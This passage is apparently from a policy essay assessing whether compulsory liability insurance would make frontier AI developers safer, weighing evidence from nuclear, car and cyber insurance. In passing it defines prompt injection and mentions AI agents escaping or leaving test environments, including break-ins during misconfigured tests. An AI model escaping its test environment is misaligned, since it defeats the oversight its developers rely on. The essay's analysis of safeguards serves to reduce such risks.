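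*A Study on the Impact of Environmental Liability Insurance* (Wu, 2025) is broader but provides less evidence about accidents. It linked the growth of this insurance to lower industrial carbon emissions in Chinese provinces from 2010 to 2020. Provinces where more firms insure may also have stricter officials or cleaner industries, and controlling for lasting differences between provinces would not remove every such influence.

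Research on car insurance is similarly mixed. Trout cites one study that found strong signs of moral hazard among insured drivers. In another, safer drivers were more likely to let an insurer monitor them for a possible discount, and they became 30% safer when monitored. Insurance seems to reduce harm most reliably when the insurer can observe something closely linked to the risk, such as a tank's age or a driver's habits, and charges accordingly.

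### Nuclear inspections

Nuclear power resembles AI in that severe accidents are rare. American Nuclear Insurers' inspection ratings correlate with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety reports, but this does not show that the inspections make plants safer.

ANI's and the NRC's ratings might agree because both rely on the same information. If ANI's engineers copied the NRC's conclusions, the correlation would be perfect even though their inspections had added nothing. Good managers may also earn high marks from both, but they would have run a safe plant anyway. To show that ANI improved safety, researchers would need to find that plants improved after the insurer raised their premiums, and by more than similar plants whose premiums stayed the same.

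The history of US plants cannot settle this either. They became safer after Three Mile Island, but in the same period the government tightened its rules and the industry set up its own inspection body. The accident also happened at a plant that already had liability insurance, which Trout admits supports the sceptics. But one accident cannot show that the earlier inspections were useless, since nobody knows how many accidents would have happened without them.

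### The argument from cyber insurance

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, draw on cyber insurance to argue that holding developers responsible for harm may not be the most effective way to make AI safer, partly because insurers would struggle to tell careful developers from careless ones.

Cyber insurers base their prices largely on facts they can easily check, such as a customer's size and industry. They find it much harder to judge how well the customer protects its systems, and attackers keep changing their methods. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, insurers also send lawyers after a breach to hide damaging information. This can reduce what the customer owes, but it keeps other companies from learning what went wrong.

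AI developers would probably be even harder to judge, because most of the people who understand frontier models work for the developers. Reddy suggests in a personal essay that insurers would need standard safety tests and better ways of studying how models work internally before they could compare developers.

Trout accepts much of this but thinks insurers could still be useful. One way is to refuse cover to a company that lacks a particular safeguard, which they can do even if they cannot calculate a discount for having it. Cyber insurers, for example, required customers to use multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides a password. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, insurers' worries helped make this standard. Trout suggests that AI insurers could require defences against prompt injection, in which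 someone hides instructions in material that a model will read.

Insurers could also use crude prices to limit the amount of risky activity, which economists distinguish from how carefully it is done. A driver can reduce accidents by driving more carefully or by driving fewer miles, and a developer can similarly reduce risk by adding safeguards or releasing fewer models. An insurer that cannot judge a developer's safeguards can still charge more if the developer's models are more widely used.

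The argument about conditions is fairly convincing. Multi-factor authentication is easy to check, and insurers had good reason to think it worked. Nobody has found an equally simple safeguard against AI catastrophes, and a defence against prompt injection would not stop a developer's own agent from escaping a test. But insurers could insist on basic precautions, such as disconnecting test systems from the internet and giving a named employee the power to stop a test. The break-ins of July 2026, some of which happened during misconfigured tests, suggest that even leading developers could benefit from such conditions.

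The argument about crude prices is weaker. Suppose two developers of the same size each buy $2 billion of cover. One has a 0.5% chance each year of a loss that uses up the cover, and the other has a 2% chance, so their expected annual losses are $10 million and $40 million. An insurer that cannot tell them apart charges each $25 million, plus its costs. Together they pay the right amount, but the careful developer pays $15 million too much and the careless one $15 million too little.

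Such a price also has to rise with the activity that creates the risk. A price based on revenue discourages sales to harmless customers as much as it discourages dangerous training runs, and a developer could train a more dangerous model without paying more until that model brought in revenue. An insurer could instead charge for each large training run, but if the total stays near a quarter of 1% of revenue, the largest developers are unlikely to train fewer models.

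Schwarcz and Wolff seem right that insurers cannot yet reward small differences in safety, but Trout also seems right that they could still enforce a basic standard. That would be useful, though a safety agency could do the same without an insurance market.

### Public regulation and small entrants

Some critics worry that insurers would crowd out public regulation, because legislators might see less need to pay for government experts if insurers became the main inspectors of AI. Trout takes this concern seriously but replies that private and public rules can support each other. Car insurers, for example, lobbied the US government to require airbags. He also notes that the threat of government action can keep private inspectors strict.

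The Chinese finding that moral hazard was weaker under strict officials supports combining insurance with government oversight. Relying on insurers alone would be risky because they can withdraw cover. CSIS describes insurance as already the most important regulator of how US businesses use AI, but says insurers currently regulate by withdrawing cover instead of setting standards. A government without its own inspectors could no longer monitor developers once their insurers left. A mandate could reduce this risk by requiring insurers to give regulators their inspection reports.

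Insurers might also lobby to limit what developers owe. Trout answers that lawyers for injured people lobby on the other side, that courts tend to award more against insured defendants, and that a study of US laws restricting lawsuits found little sign of insurers' influence. These points are only partly reassuring, because if developers owned their insurer, as Trout would like, the whole industry would have one organisation with a strong interest in weaker liability.

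The burden on small developers is harder to avoid. Trout puts annual revenue in mid-2025 at about $100 million for the AI company Cohere and $30 million for Mistral. Companies of that size would need investors' money to pay a premium of $160 million a year.

Yet insurance could do the most to make these companies more careful, because they have the least to lose. Trout suggests the required cover could grow with a developer's activity. A start-up that does a twentieth as much as the largest developers might need $100 million of cover, costing $8 million a year. But a powerful model can do as much damage when a small company runs it as when a large one does, so the lower requirement would leave the start-up largely judgment-proof.

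A legislature could instead require cover only from developers whose models exceed a high capability threshold, and require the full amount from all of them. This would keep some start-ups out of frontier development, and it would be justified only if the insurer charged them for their actual risk. If the insurer were a mutual, its members would have a reason to overcharge a new rival or turn it away. The law should therefore require the mutual to publish its entry standards and allow rejected developers to appeal to a regulator.

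### Signs that a regulator could check

A regulator could not judge a mandate by counting catastrophes, because there might be none for decades with or without it. It could count smaller incidents, such as AI agents leaving a test environment, but the number might rise just because insurers made developers report more. The insurers' conduct would show earlier and more clearly whether the mandate was making developers safer.

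**Premium differences between firms.** If every developer pays the same rate, or the rate depends only on revenue, a developer cannot lower its premium by taking more care. Comparing premiums between developers would prove little because there are only a handful of them. The regulator could learn more by checking whether a developer's premium fell after it improved its safeguards. It could also ask the insurer to quote for the same developer with and without a particular safeguard. Small differences would not always mean that the insurer was ignoring safety, because much of the premium may pay for capital held against a disaster that hits every developer at once.

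A long list of conditions set by an insurer is weak evidence that compulsory cover makes developers safer if they already met them all. The regulator should record each developer's practices before the mandate starts and count only the changes that the insurer required. A delayed release or a redesigned test would be better evidence than a new policy document.

The regulator should ask who carried out each insurance inspection, whether the inspectors could test models before release, and how many of their recommendations the developer followed. It should also insist on written reports, because an insurer worried about lawsuits may prefer not to record problems.

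If insurers never refuse to cover a developer, their standards may be too low to matter. If they refuse every developer, they are avoiding AI rather than singling out careless companies. The most convincing sign that compulsory cover makes developers safer would be an insurer that refused a developer over a stated safety failing, then sold it a policy after checking that the developer had fixed the problem.
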